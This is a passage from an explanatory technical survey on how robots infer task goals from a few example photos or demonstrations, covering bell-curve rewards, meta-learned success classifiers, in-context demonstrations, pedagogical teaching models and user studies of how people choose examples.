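A robot that searches a few photos for any combination of features that stays constant will always find accidental ones. Suppose the lamp's brightness, on some scale, is 3 in the first photo and 5 in the second, and the sugar bowl's distance from the table's edge is 10 cm in the first and 14 cm in the second. Twice the brightness minus the distance is −4 both times. The two photos fit this rule as well as they fit "the mug is on the coaster", so the robot needs either a prior preference for sensible relations or a third photo to rule it out.

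### How many settings are enough?

A setting here means a kitchen on a particular occasion, with its own light, background and clutter. For features that are either on or off, the number of settings needed grows slowly with the number of features. The chance that at least one of n irrelevant features stays constant is at most n × 2^−(K−1), where K now counts settings. Keeping it below 5% takes 9 settings for ten features and 16 for a thousand. If a person deliberately changes everything irrelevant between photos, two photos are enough.

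Ruling out accidental combinations takes far more settings. Two points always lie on a line, which is why some rule connected the lamp's brightness and the bowl's distance in two photos. A third photo breaks that rule unless it happens to fall on the same line. Likewise, d settings always satisfy at least one linear equation in d quantities, so a learner needs at least d + 1 settings to rule out every such equation. For a thousand irrelevant quantities, that is 1,001 settings instead of 16. An embedding of 512 numbers that all shift with the setting would need 513.

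Having failure examples as well as successes doesn't remove this limit. Invariant risk minimization trains a predictor, such as a success classifier, on labelled data from several environments. It looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. If a lit lamp is associated with success in one kitchen and with failure in another, no single way of using the lamp is best in both, so the method should drop it.

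Suppose there are d irrelevant features, and that in environment e feature j averages m_ej in successes and −m_ej in failures, with the same random scatter everywhere. A weighted sum of the features, with weights w_j, averages Σ_j w_j m_ej in successes. The sum predicts success equally well in every environment if this average is the same in each, say 1. This gives one equation per environment, with d unknown weights. With d environments or fewer there is generally a solution, and the method does not rule it out. Using the sum also lowers the predictor's error on the training data, but the sum may not predict success at all in a new kitchen.

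With more than d environments there is generally no solution, so this particular problem disappears. That guarantee covers only weighted sums. A neural network can also form nonlinear combinations, and for any finite number of environments, some nonlinear combination stays constant across all of them. More environments still help in practice, but having d + 1 of them guarantees nothing for a network unless its designers also restrict which combinations it can form.

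## How do learning systems turn a set of examples into a goal?

Ruling out features one at a time works when the list is short, but a robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward for every state it might reach, including states unlike any of the examples. Two older methods derive such a reward from a small set of successes, each restricting the possible goals in a different way. Nasiriany and colleagues assume that the goal is a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, first train a network on many other tasks, so that a few examples of a new task are enough.

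### Fitting a bell curve to the successes

DisCo RL (Nasiriany et al., 2021) fits a bell curve to K observations in which the task is done, then rewards a policy for reaching states that are probable under that curve. The curve that makes the K observations most probable has their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The reward for a state s is −½(s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ). Because the formula divides by the covariance, a deviation of a given size from the mean lowers the reward less in directions in which the examples varied more.

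Suppose the user photographs the mug on the coaster at many places along the table, and the robot can read both positions from the photos. Across the examples, the coaster's position c has a standard deviation of 20 cm. The mug's offset from the coaster, m − c, varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The cost then works out as

cost = ½ [((c − c̄)/20)² + ((m − c − ō)/0.5)²]

where c̄ is the coaster's average position and ō the average offset. Carrying both objects 20 cm along the table from their average positions leaves the offset unchanged and costs ½ × 1² = 0.5. Moving only the mug, by 5 cm, changes the offset by ten standard deviations and costs ½ × 10² = 50. The robot therefore learns to follow the coaster, although nobody defined a feature for the mug's position relative to it. The off-diagonal entries of Σ supply that relation.

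The fit can't distinguish features that define the task from those that match across the examples by coincidence. If the lamp was on in every example, its variance is zero and the formula divides by zero. With a little measurement noise, the variance is tiny instead, and the formula penalizes turning the lamp off more than any misplaced mug. It also penalizes departures from accidental combinations of features when there are too few examples to rule those combinations out.

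Nasiriany and colleagues set every entry of Σ⁻¹ with absolute value below 0.25 to zero. For a quantity that varies independently of the rest, the entry is one over its variance, so the quantity drops out of the reward if its standard deviation exceeds 2. Whether it does can depend on the units. If a sugar bowl's position has a standard deviation of 20 cm, it drops out when the robot measures in centimetres but stays in when it measures in metres. A lamp that happened to be on in every example has a large entry, so it stays in the reward whatever the units.

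A single bell curve also has only one peak. If either of two coasters 60 cm apart will do, and half the examples show each, the mean lies halfway between them, and the robot gets its highest reward for putting the mug on the bare table. To allow for several peaks, the researchers use a mixture of four bell curves, each with its own mean and covariance. In principle, a distribution can express any goal, because every reward r(s) has a matching distribution, proportional to e^(r(s)), whose logarithm equals r(s) plus a constant. But the robot can learn only the goals that the designer's chosen family of distributions can express.

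Photos have to be compressed before the system can fit a bell curve to them. Each image is 48 by 48 pixels in colour, or 6,912 numbers, and a covariance matrix for these would have nearly 24 million distinct entries, too many for fifty examples to determine. A variational autoencoder, trained beforehand on 5,000 randomly collected images, reduces each photo to a short list of numbers, and the system fits the bell curve to these lists. A number that varies widely between the examples gets a wide curve and little weight. This version treats each number in the list separately, so it cannot express the kind of relation that tied the mug to the coaster unless one of the numbers already encodes it.

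### What the tests of DisCo RL cover

The researchers tested each kind of distribution on one simulated task, using 30 to 50 success examples for each. With a single bell curve, a robot arm had to move a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks. With a mixture of four bell curves, a cursor had to carry an object to any one of four places. With the autoencoder, the arm had to use only images to move its hand to a fixed position while ignoring visual distractions.

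The main comparison was with VICE, an earlier method that trains a success classifier. VICE treats the user's examples as successes and the states the robot has visited as failures, and uses the logarithm of the classifier's output as the reward. DisCo RL ended closer to the goal than VICE on all three tasks, and often did about as well as a robot that received the true reward.

VICE often failed to learn at all. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers had used hundreds to thousands of examples. The result therefore supports using bell curves when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show which method would work better with a thousand. The image task was probably also an easy one, since the hand is among the largest things that move in the picture, and an autoencoder tends to store large things first.

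VICE needs a new classifier for every task, while DisCo RL can train one policy for many tasks, with μ and Σ as inputs. During training, DisCo RL reuses old attempts with different goals, replacing μ with a state the robot reached and picking Σ at random from those used before.

A variant of the method deals directly with the problem of a single complete goal. Suppose the robot has to reproduce a finished arrangement s_f of four blocks, one block at a time. For the step "red block in place", the designers collect 30 to 50 pairs (s, s_f). In each pair, s is a state in which the red block stands where s_f puts it. The system fits one bell curve to the pairs, with mean (μ₁, μ₂) and covariance blocks Σ₁₁, Σ₁₂, Σ₂₁ and Σ₂₂. For a new s_f, the goal for this step is then a bell curve with

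mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹(s_f − μ₂)

covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁

The red block's position in s always equals its position in s_f, so the new mean copies it from s_f and the new covariance allows it almost no variation. If the other blocks' positions in s are unrelated to s_f, they keep their average and full spread, and the robot incurs little penalty wherever it leaves them. From the pairs, the system learns which part of a finished scene matters for this step, and afterwards it needs only one finished scene to set the goal.

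In all three simulated environments, this variant completed more steps on new arrangements than a policy that tried to reach all of s_f at once, even though that policy trained on the true distance to the goal. The designers divided the task into steps and supplied the pairs for each step.

### Learning from other tasks what to ignore

Xie and colleagues infer the goal from five success images, without assuming anything about the shape of the goal set. Five images can easily share features that have nothing to do with the task, so the method also uses information from other tasks.

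The designers first collect images from many training tasks, each labelled as a success or a failure. The training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task and a few of its success images.
2. Adjust the classifier's parameters θ by one step of gradient descent on those images, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). L is the penalty for classifying the images wrongly, and α sets the size of the step.
3. Test the adjusted classifier on other images of the same task, including failures.
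4. Change the original θ so that the adjusted version would have made fewer mistakes.

Training produces a starting point θ that one small adjustment on a handful of successes turns into a working classifier for a new task. A classifier trained only on successes could fit its examples by labeling everything a success. The failures in step 3 prevent this, so the user never has to supply any. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success, or zero if this falls below a threshold that the researchers chose using separate tasks.

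For a real robot arm that arranges objects, the researchers built 122 training tasks. Each task specified the relative position of two objects, such as one to the left of the other, and had roughly 25 examples of success and 45 of failure. The arm's position has no bearing on success, so they randomized it in every image. The classifier therefore could not improve its predictions in any task by using the arm's position. They also added randomly placed distractors to about a third of the images. For a task about the shape of a rope, they varied the rope's colour and its position on the table among the successes, and bent it slightly.

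The designers, not the user's five images, supplied these invariances. The images only have to indicate which arrangement the user wants, among the kinds covered in training. This is why the method needs so few examples, but it also limits what a user can ask for. Someone who wants a red rope, or wants the arm out of the way at the end, would have trouble conveying it with any five images, because 122 or 360 earlier tasks have trained the classifier to ignore such things.

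The researchers compared the classifier with two baselines that measured the distance to the nearest of the same five images, one using pixels and the other using an autoencoder's embedding.

| Source of the reward | Navigation: success rate | Rope: median distance from the goal shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 33.0% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder distance | 44.0% | 0.59 |
| Adapted classifier | 77.8% | 0.27 |
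| True distance | not tested | 0.16 |

The navigation figures come from 45 trials in a simulated 3D world, where the robot had to find a particular object and a person judged the result. The target objects had all appeared in training, but in other combinations. The rope figures cover 30 new shapes, also in simulation. In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy still earned a high reward because it found states that the classifier wrongly accepted. This is a known problem with learned rewards.

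On the real arm, the researchers tested 20 tasks with objects that were new to the classifier. The classifier did substantially better than either distance. In the examples they show, the planner that used a distance moved the arm to match its pose in the success image and neglected the objects, as one would expect given how many pixels the arm takes up. The planner caused about half of the classifier method's failures on single tasks. The most common failure overall came from distractor objects that had not appeared in the training images. The classifier had learned to ignore the distractors it was trained with, but it did not always ignore new ones.

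*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) reports a similar limit with goals instead of distractors. The system trained on arrangements in which pairs of objects stand in some relation, then learned each new arrangement from three to five demonstrations. Average accuracy on new kinds of arrangement was 0.82, but only 0.44 for a circle. A circle depends on all the objects at once, which may be why training on pairs didn't help much.

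### Classifiers and preferences since then

Success classifiers are still in use, with better training data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, which trains a classifier on examples and adds new examples where the classifier makes mistakes, and RoboReward, which learns from robot videos that include natural failures and partly finished attempts.

Other systems replace the per-task examples with a vision-language model, a network that learns from images and text and can answer questions about pictures. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a system that uses a written instruction and ten frames of an attempt to estimate whether the robot succeeded. On 268 new recordings from one robot model, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2%. The user doesn't have to provide images of success, but the written instruction then has to specify the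 goal.

Results on other robots and tasks may be worse. In *FailBench* (2026), models with extra training in detecting robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether parts touch, and guessing scores 0.50. The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. A judge with this bias would probably accept a dirty mug if it couldn't see inside.

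Some household tidying systems infer a person's goals from that person's earlier arrangements. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) collected 110,000 examples from 72 people, covering 93 objects. Its language-model system takes in several of a user's earlier arrangements and the current, partly tidied room, then describes the user's preferences in a format that allows several valid places for one object, such as either of two coasters. In *Learn from the Past* (2025), a language model uses the most similar arrangement on record, so that "put an orange in a bowl" can guide "place an apple on a plate". Because it uses only the closest match, it can't compare examples to find which features can vary.

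### Examples as part of the input

Many systems from 2026 put the examples into the network's input along with the current camera view and keep the parameters fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples are usually demonstrations, recordings of someone doing the task, and show both the finished state and how to reach it.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose vision-language model, without training it on robot tasks. Given one image of the desired layout, the model arranged blocks into a T shape in three out of three trials and did the same with a set of fruit, taking 12 to 16 minutes per trial. The paper gives no success rates for these tasks without the image. The robot had to reproduce the layout shown, so the tests don't show whether the model can separate the relevant parts of a photo from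 the rest. Showing the model one video of a person picking up a towel or a notebook raised its success from none in three trials to two in three. No condition used more than one example.

Models that learn to follow demonstrations need varied training data, as the classifier of Xie and colleagues did. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to copy a drawing from one demonstration. In each training step, the policy receives one demonstration of a task and learns to produce the actions in other demonstrations of the same task, in which the board lies at a different angle. As with the randomly placed arm, the training data determines which differences the policy learns to ignore.

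For a fixed total number of demonstrations, spreading them over more drawings gave better results on new drawings. The error kept falling until the training set had roughly 1,000 different drawings. For tabletop tasks that combine familiar steps, a few hundred different tasks were enough for demonstrations to help.

A policy trained on only three tasks often did the wrong one. Patel and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to fold a sweater's left arm, its right arm or its bottom edge, and then gave it a new demonstration of one of these folds. It folded the right arm correctly in all 25 trials, the left arm in 19 and the bottom edge in 15. A policy instructed in words succeeded in 25, 24 and 25 trials, respectively. In six of the ten failures on the bottom edge, the robot competently folded the right arm instead. The researchers suspect that details such as the length of the demonstration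 and the way the sweater lay made the task harder to identify.

In the same study, the error on new drawings in simulation was 80.7% lower with a demonstration than with a goal image of the finished drawing. This is weak evidence about ambiguity, since a finished drawing leaves little doubt about the goal. The goal-image policy mainly lacked guidance on how to produce the drawing.

*VICTR* (Clark, Feng and Zhang, 2026) compares the current view with a demonstration video to estimate how far along the task is, then passes the matching part of the video to the policy. On real tasks outside the training data, it succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for an ordinary fine-tuned policy.

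### Does a larger or more varied set help?

In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) varied the number of demonstrations. Their system compresses each demonstration into a short code. Training rewards codes that help predict the next important moment of a new attempt at the same task, and penalizes codes that predict it no better than codes from a demonstration of a different task.

Going from one demonstration to sixteen raised the success rate on new tasks by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points across four sets of simulated tasks. The largest gain, from 63.0% to 69.1%, came on a set where every task has the same scene, so the scene can't be used to identify the task. A version without the prediction training did no better with more examples, succeeding 67.1% of the time with one demonstration and 64.2% with eight. A real robot succeeded in 21 of 25 trials with eight videos of human hands and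 15 of 25 with one video, a difference that could be due to chance.

Success rates fell when the collection was more varied. The next table shows the rates with eight demonstrations, by what the collection contained and how the system picked the eight.

| How the system picks the eight | Ordinary collection | More varied starting layouts | 16 irrelevant demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.2% | 55.1% | 66.9% |
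| Most similar first image (better of two encoders) | 84.8% | 66.0% | 79.1% |
| Best at predicting the other demonstrations | 85.5% | 74.0% | 82.7% |

With random picks, varied layouts lowered performance by 25 points. The demonstrations help identify the goal, but they also give the policy movements to follow, and one from a very different layout is probably a worse guide to where the arm should go. Varied successes can therefore reveal which features are irrelevant and still make the movements harder to follow. DisCo RL doesn't face this conflict because its examples show only finished states.

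The best selection method in the table scores each demonstration by how well its code predicts what happens in the others. Liang and colleagues note that this assumes most of the collection shows the intended task. The method filters out irrelevant demonstrations well, but it might also filter out the unusual success that shows the lamp doesn't matter.

They also tested collections whose demonstrations disagreed about the goal. With eight videos of human hands, the robot reached the goal shown by the majority in 10 of 15 trials. Counting only the majority's goal as a success assumes that the minority demonstrations are mistakes. If the user approved all the demonstrations, every demonstrated outcome is in the goal set, and the mixture in DisCo RL would reward each one.

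When two features always occur together, like the cup and the bowl beside it in *CIVIL*'s (2025) example, the kind of variety in the demonstrations matters more than the amount. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred mostly with its own background colour. Against the background that went with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, making that book fall, and succeeded in 44% of trials. *CUPID* estimates which demonstrations cause failures and removes them. After it removed half the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials.

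Removing examples works only if some of the remaining ones separate the two features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) studied a robot learning a feature for closeness to a laptop in a scene that also contained a cup. When the examples varied only the robot's arm, every model tied the feature to the area around the starting positions of the laptop and the cup instead of the laptop itself. With examples in which the laptop moved away, a model that represents relations between objects learned a feature close to the correct one.

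## What does a teacher's choice of examples reveal?

Someone teaching a robot the mug task picks the photos they think will convey the goal, whereas the size principle assumes random draws from the goal set. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, illustrate the difference with even numbers. Three random draws with replacement from a finite list of even numbers are as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. A teacher would choose 2, 18, 202, because a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that "even" means "the number 2".

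A learner can conclude more from examples if it knows that a teacher chose them. Three 2s shown by a helpful teacher are strong evidence for "the number 2", since a teacher who meant "even" would have included other even numbers.

### Two equations that depend on each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turn this into a pair of equations. Let h be a possible goal and d a set of examples. Then

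P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and P(h) is the learner's prior. In the first equation, a teacher with goal h favours examples that would make the learner believe in h. The second is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows the teacher chooses this way. α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the goal, and at very large α the teacher always picks the most convincing ones. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout, so a teacher is twice as likely to choose a set of photos that makes the learner twice as sure of the right goal.

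Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so the calculation needs a starting point, such as a literal learner who treats the examples as random draws from the goal set. A teacher chooses examples to suit that learner, and a pragmatic learner then interprets the examples as coming from that teacher. Shafto and colleagues repeat these steps until the probabilities stop changing and use the result as their prediction. They don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

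### Two photos with the lamp on

Suppose the user sends two photos of the mug on its coaster, and the lamp is on in both. The robot has two hypotheses, "the lamp must be on" and "the lamp is irrelevant", and it assigned them equal probability before seeing the photos.

If the lamp must be on, two random draws from the goal set will always both show it on. If the lamp is irrelevant, both will show it on a quarter of the time. The literal learner therefore gives "the lamp must be on" a probability of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.80.

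The pragmatic learner instead calculates how often a helpful teacher would send these photos if the lamp were irrelevant. The next table shows the calculation for α = 1.

| Lamp in the two photos | Literal learner's belief that the lamp is irrelevant | How often a helpful teacher sends this pair if the lamp is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| On, on | 0.20 | 0.20/3.20 = 6.25% |
| On, off | 1 | 1/3.20 = 31.25% |
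| Off, on | 1 | 31.25% |
| Off, off | 1 | 31.25% |

A teacher who needs the lamp on must send two lamp-on photos, while a helpful teacher for whom the lamp is irrelevant would do so only one time in sixteen. The pragmatic learner's probability for "the lamp must be on" is therefore 1/(1 + 1/16) = 0.94. Another round of this reasoning raises it to 0.98, and a third to 0.99. In the limit, a teacher who doesn't care about the lamp never sends two lamp-on photos, so a learner who sees two is certain that the lamp must be on.

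These figures depend on which goals the robot considers. If it also considers "the lamp must be off" and splits the prior for "the lamp matters" equally between on and off, the probability of "the lamp must be on" after two lamp-on photos is 0.67 for the literal learner and 0.80 after one pragmatic round.

Now suppose the user took both photos on the same evening, when the lamp was on anyway. The photos then give no evidence about whether the lamp is part of the goal, so the correct probability is 0.50. The literal learner is overconfident at 0.80, and the pragmatic learner is much more so at 0.94, which is odds of 16 to 1 when they should be even.

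A more careful robot would allow for both kinds of user. Let w be the probability that the user is a helpful teacher, and 1 − w the probability that they took all the photos in one evening with the lamp already on. If the lamp is irrelevant, the chance of two lamp-on photos is w/16 + (1 − w). With w = 0.9, the probability that the lamp must be on drops from 0.94 to 0.86. More photos don't help much, because a user with the lamp on all evening could send any number of them. With w = 0.9, the probability cannot exceed 1/1.1, or 0.91.

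The assumption of a helpful teacher also makes sense only for features the user could have changed. A user can easily switch off a lamp between photos, so leaving it on might mean that the lamp matters. Users teaching a task with mugs won't change the wallpaper, and a robot that expected them to would soon be sure that the wallpaper is part of the task.

### The smallest set of photos that teaches a goal

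A teacher who knows how the learner reasons can work out which examples to give. Researchers call this machine teaching. A teaching set is a set of examples that leaves the learner with only one possible goal.

When a goal is modeled as a subset S of two-valued features, two photos of the finished task rule out every irrelevant feature if all the irrelevant features change between them. The remaining possible goals are the subsets of S, including the empty one. To show that each feature in S matters, the user needs one failure photo per feature, with that feature wrong and the rest of S right. The total is |S| + 2 photos, where |S| is the number of relevant features.

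If only the mug's place matters, the teacher needs three photos: the original, one with the lamp, bowl and daylight all changed, and one with the mug off the coaster, marked as wrong. If the lamp matters too, the teacher needs four. The number of irrelevant features doesn't change these counts, though it would if the photos were drawn at random.

However, the user has to change every irrelevant feature in the second photo, including ones they have never noticed. They also have to know what the robot counts as a feature.

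### Do people choose informative examples?

In simple games, teachers choose examples that help a learner find the answer. Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students a rectangle on a screen and had them mark two points to help someone else guess where it was. Each point was labeled as inside or outside the rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points fell in corner regions, and 97% of the outside points fell in the band closest to the edge.

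These choices resemble a teaching set. Two opposite corners show how far the rectangle extends, just as two photos of the mug at opposite edges of the coaster would show how much its position may vary. A point just outside the edge is like a failure photo in which only one thing is wrong.

Learners also took the teacher's intentions into account. When they believed a teacher had chosen the points, they drew rectangles with the points near the corners. Learners who picked the points themselves and then learned whether each was inside the rectangle showed no significant preference for corners.

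Ho and colleagues tested whether people also teach this way when they demonstrate a task. In one experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned money for reaching the right goal, and others for showing a partner which goal was right. Although arriving at the goal would have identified it anyway, participants who were showing it took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

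Their other experiment is closer to the problem of the mug photo. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. White tiles were always safe. Participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it walked on safe coloured tiles even when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. They revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. An observer who sees someone step on an orange tile unnecessarily can infer that orange is safe, just as someone who sees the lamp on in one photo and off in another can infer that the lamp doesn't matter.

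Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. It recovered the true rules better from the routes of people who were showing the task than from those of people who were just doing it. The algorithm does not account for teaching, so informative examples can help even a learner that takes them literally.

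Participants in these experiments knew which features were in question. In the tile experiment, they had also spent eight rounds learning the rules, so they knew what it was like not to know them. Someone photographing a kitchen to show a robot its goal has neither advantage.

### Robots that expect to be taught

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the interaction between a person and a robot as a two-player game. Both receive the person's reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The paper proves that the person shouldn't always act as they would alone, because it can be worth giving up some reward now to teach the robot what to do later. Teaching follows from both players trying to earn as much reward as they can, without a separate rule requiring it.

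The 2017 paper *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* applies the idea to a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot cook together but the robot doesn't know which of several recipes the person wants. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, the robot can infer that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to correct the robot's belief. The pair made the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person acted without considering what the robot would infer. The simulated person behaved the way the robot expected, and the advantage appeared only as the person's choices became less noisy.

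Solving such games exactly is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger ones and found that teaching behaviour emerges there too, but says its method is still far from handling the high-dimensional real world. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that doing a task well may be easier for the human than teaching it optimally, since a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

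Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, replaced the person with another robot. In their simulation, a teacher demonstrates one of 35 arrangements of three blocks, and a learner has to infer which arrangement it is and then reproduce it. The learner computes

P(g | d) ∝ P(g) · Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

where d is the demonstration, π is the learner's own policy, and the product runs over the steps of the demonstration. In other words, it finds the goal under which it would have been most likely to act as the teacher did.

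An ordinary teacher learns only to reach its goals, while the pedagogical teacher gets an extra reward during training whenever it can infer its goal from its own movements. In one example, the red and green blocks start close together and the blue one is further away. The ordinary teacher moves the blue block next to the red one both for "blue close to red" and for "all three close together". The pedagogical teacher moves the red block to the blue one for "blue close to red", which leaves the green block behind. In 500 situations chosen for their ambiguity, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations for two different goals achieved the same goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher.

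Some learners got the same extra reward for recovering their own goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call these learners pragmatic, but unlike the pragmatic learner in the lamp example, they don't reason about why the teacher chose a demonstration. The table gives the probability of inferring the goal correctly multiplied by the probability of being able to reach it.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
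|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Good teaching matters most when examples are scarce, but 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals still adds up to 3,500. With fewer than 100 per goal, no combination of teacher and learner mastered all the goals. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, and the two had the same body and the same list of goals. A person filming a demonstration on a phone has a different body from the robot and no shared list of goals.

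Large language models can work without a fixed list of goals, because they can propose interpretations themselves. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 400 household episodes described in text. In each episode, a person does several things towards an unstated goal and then makes a vague request, and the model has to work out what they want. They compared two methods. FISER has the model reason about the person's goal before choosing an action, while CEMIR adds stories and pictures that software generates from the same text. They found no significant difference between the two in any of sixteen comparisons. The results depended mainly on how capable the model was and how ambiguous the request was.

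This is not very surprising, because the generated pictures contained no new facts about what the person wanted. A robot with two photos from one evening is in the same position, since further reasoning about the photos won't show whether the user thought about the lamp. None of the tests involved real people or photos, and the newest model in the study, GPT-5, was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

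### When the robot is wrong about the teacher

A robot may mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or mistake someone who is just doing the task for a teacher. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the second mistake is never better than the first, whatever the task.

Let T be a person who is teaching and D a person who is just doing the task. Let P be a pragmatic robot, which assumes T, and L a literal robot, which assumes D. If U is the payoff that the person and robot share, then

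U(T, P) ≥ U(T, L) ≥ U(D, L) ≥ U(D, P)

The first inequality holds because P is the best response to T. The second holds because T chooses examples to suit L, so T does at least as well with L as D does. The third holds because L is the best response to D. A literal robot with a teacher ranks second, and a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching ranks last.

The lamp example shows the same asymmetry. With a helpful teacher, the literal robot is only overcautious, assigning a probability of 0.80 when it could assign 0.94. The proof doesn't cover the user who takes both photos in one evening, because that user fits neither model, but the pragmatic robot is further from the truth in that case too.

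Milli and Dragan then reused the data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the proof suggests, the pragmatic robot learning from people who were just doing the task did significantly worse than the literal robot learning from people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach. According to the theory, the pragmatic robot should have done clearly better in that setting, as it did in simulations with artificial teachers.

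Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't always do it as the teaching model predicts. That model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

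A model that predicts people's demonstrations better doesn't necessarily infer their goals better. Milli and Dragan give a numerical example in which one model assigns the observed demonstrations four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at inferring the goals behind them. This can happen because predicting details of behaviour that are the same for every goal improves a model's fit but doesn't help it tell the goals apart. Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

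### What untrained people vary

The closest evidence on whether ordinary users vary irrelevant features comes from a study of image recognizers trained with phone photos. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 people trained an image recognizer to tell apart three similar household objects, such as three spice jars. Each person took 30 photos of each object. Participants were told that the recognizer should work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and were promised extra money for passing a robustness test.

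Of the 100 participants, 65 varied the distance to the camera, 63 the viewpoint, 39 the background and 19 the lighting. Only 11 varied all four, and 23 varied none. Four people changed the light on an object without moving it somewhere else. Five of the 23 who varied nothing said consistency was important, and one explained that the pictures ought to look similar.

The participants then tested their recognizers and could train them again, with a larger bonus if they did better. Significantly fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were making their training photos more like their test photos. Thirty people had varied nothing in their tests, so they could not notice that the recognizer might fail under other conditions. A user who teaches and tests a robot in the same kitchen on the same evening could miss such failures in the same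 way.

These figures suggest a low value of w for the lamp. If 19% of users would vary an irrelevant lamp and the rest would leave it on all evening, two lamp-on photos make it only 55% likely that the lamp must be on. This estimate is rough because Hong and colleagues' participants were teaching what an object looks like, and someone photographing a finished task may think differently about what to change.

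Detailed guidance seems to work better than a general instruction to be robust, although the evidence is about how people demonstrate movements. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices gave better demonstrations when they received a score for how useful each one was to the learner. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that such guidance improved teaching quality by 79% for the skill people practised and by 64% for other skills. Without guidance, most people varied the direction of their input but not its strength, much as the phone users varied the viewpoint but not the lighting.

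The robot's requests can also guide a teacher's choices. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) had 26 people teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Each person chose the starting positions for ten demonstrations, gave ten that the robot requested, and then chose the positions for ten more. For half of them, the robot's requests moved gradually from easy positions to hard ones. In this group, the trained robot's success rate rose by a median of 15 percentage points between the first set and the last, and 7 of the 13 people said they had started choosing positions in order of difficulty. The other half got requests based on the robot's uncertainty. Their median improvement was zero, and only one of them worked out what the requests were about.

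The two groups' robots also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't measure teaching alone. And people can see that they have to choose a starting position. None of these studies told people to change the lamp and the background between examples and then measured whether the robot learned to ignore them.

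## Can an image encoder learn to ignore what does not matter?

Hong and colleagues found that people seldom vary the lighting in their example photos, so a robot often has to learn from other data that lighting doesn't matter. The encoder, the network that turns an image into an embedding, is one place to build this in. If it gives the same embedding to two photos that differ only in lighting, a property called invariance, then nothing that uses only the embedding can respond to the lighting.

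The hard part is deciding which differences the encoder should ignore. Depending on the method, the choice comes from a designer's list, a comparison with the goal image, the robot's own actions, the passage of time, or a reward.

### Altered copies of the same image

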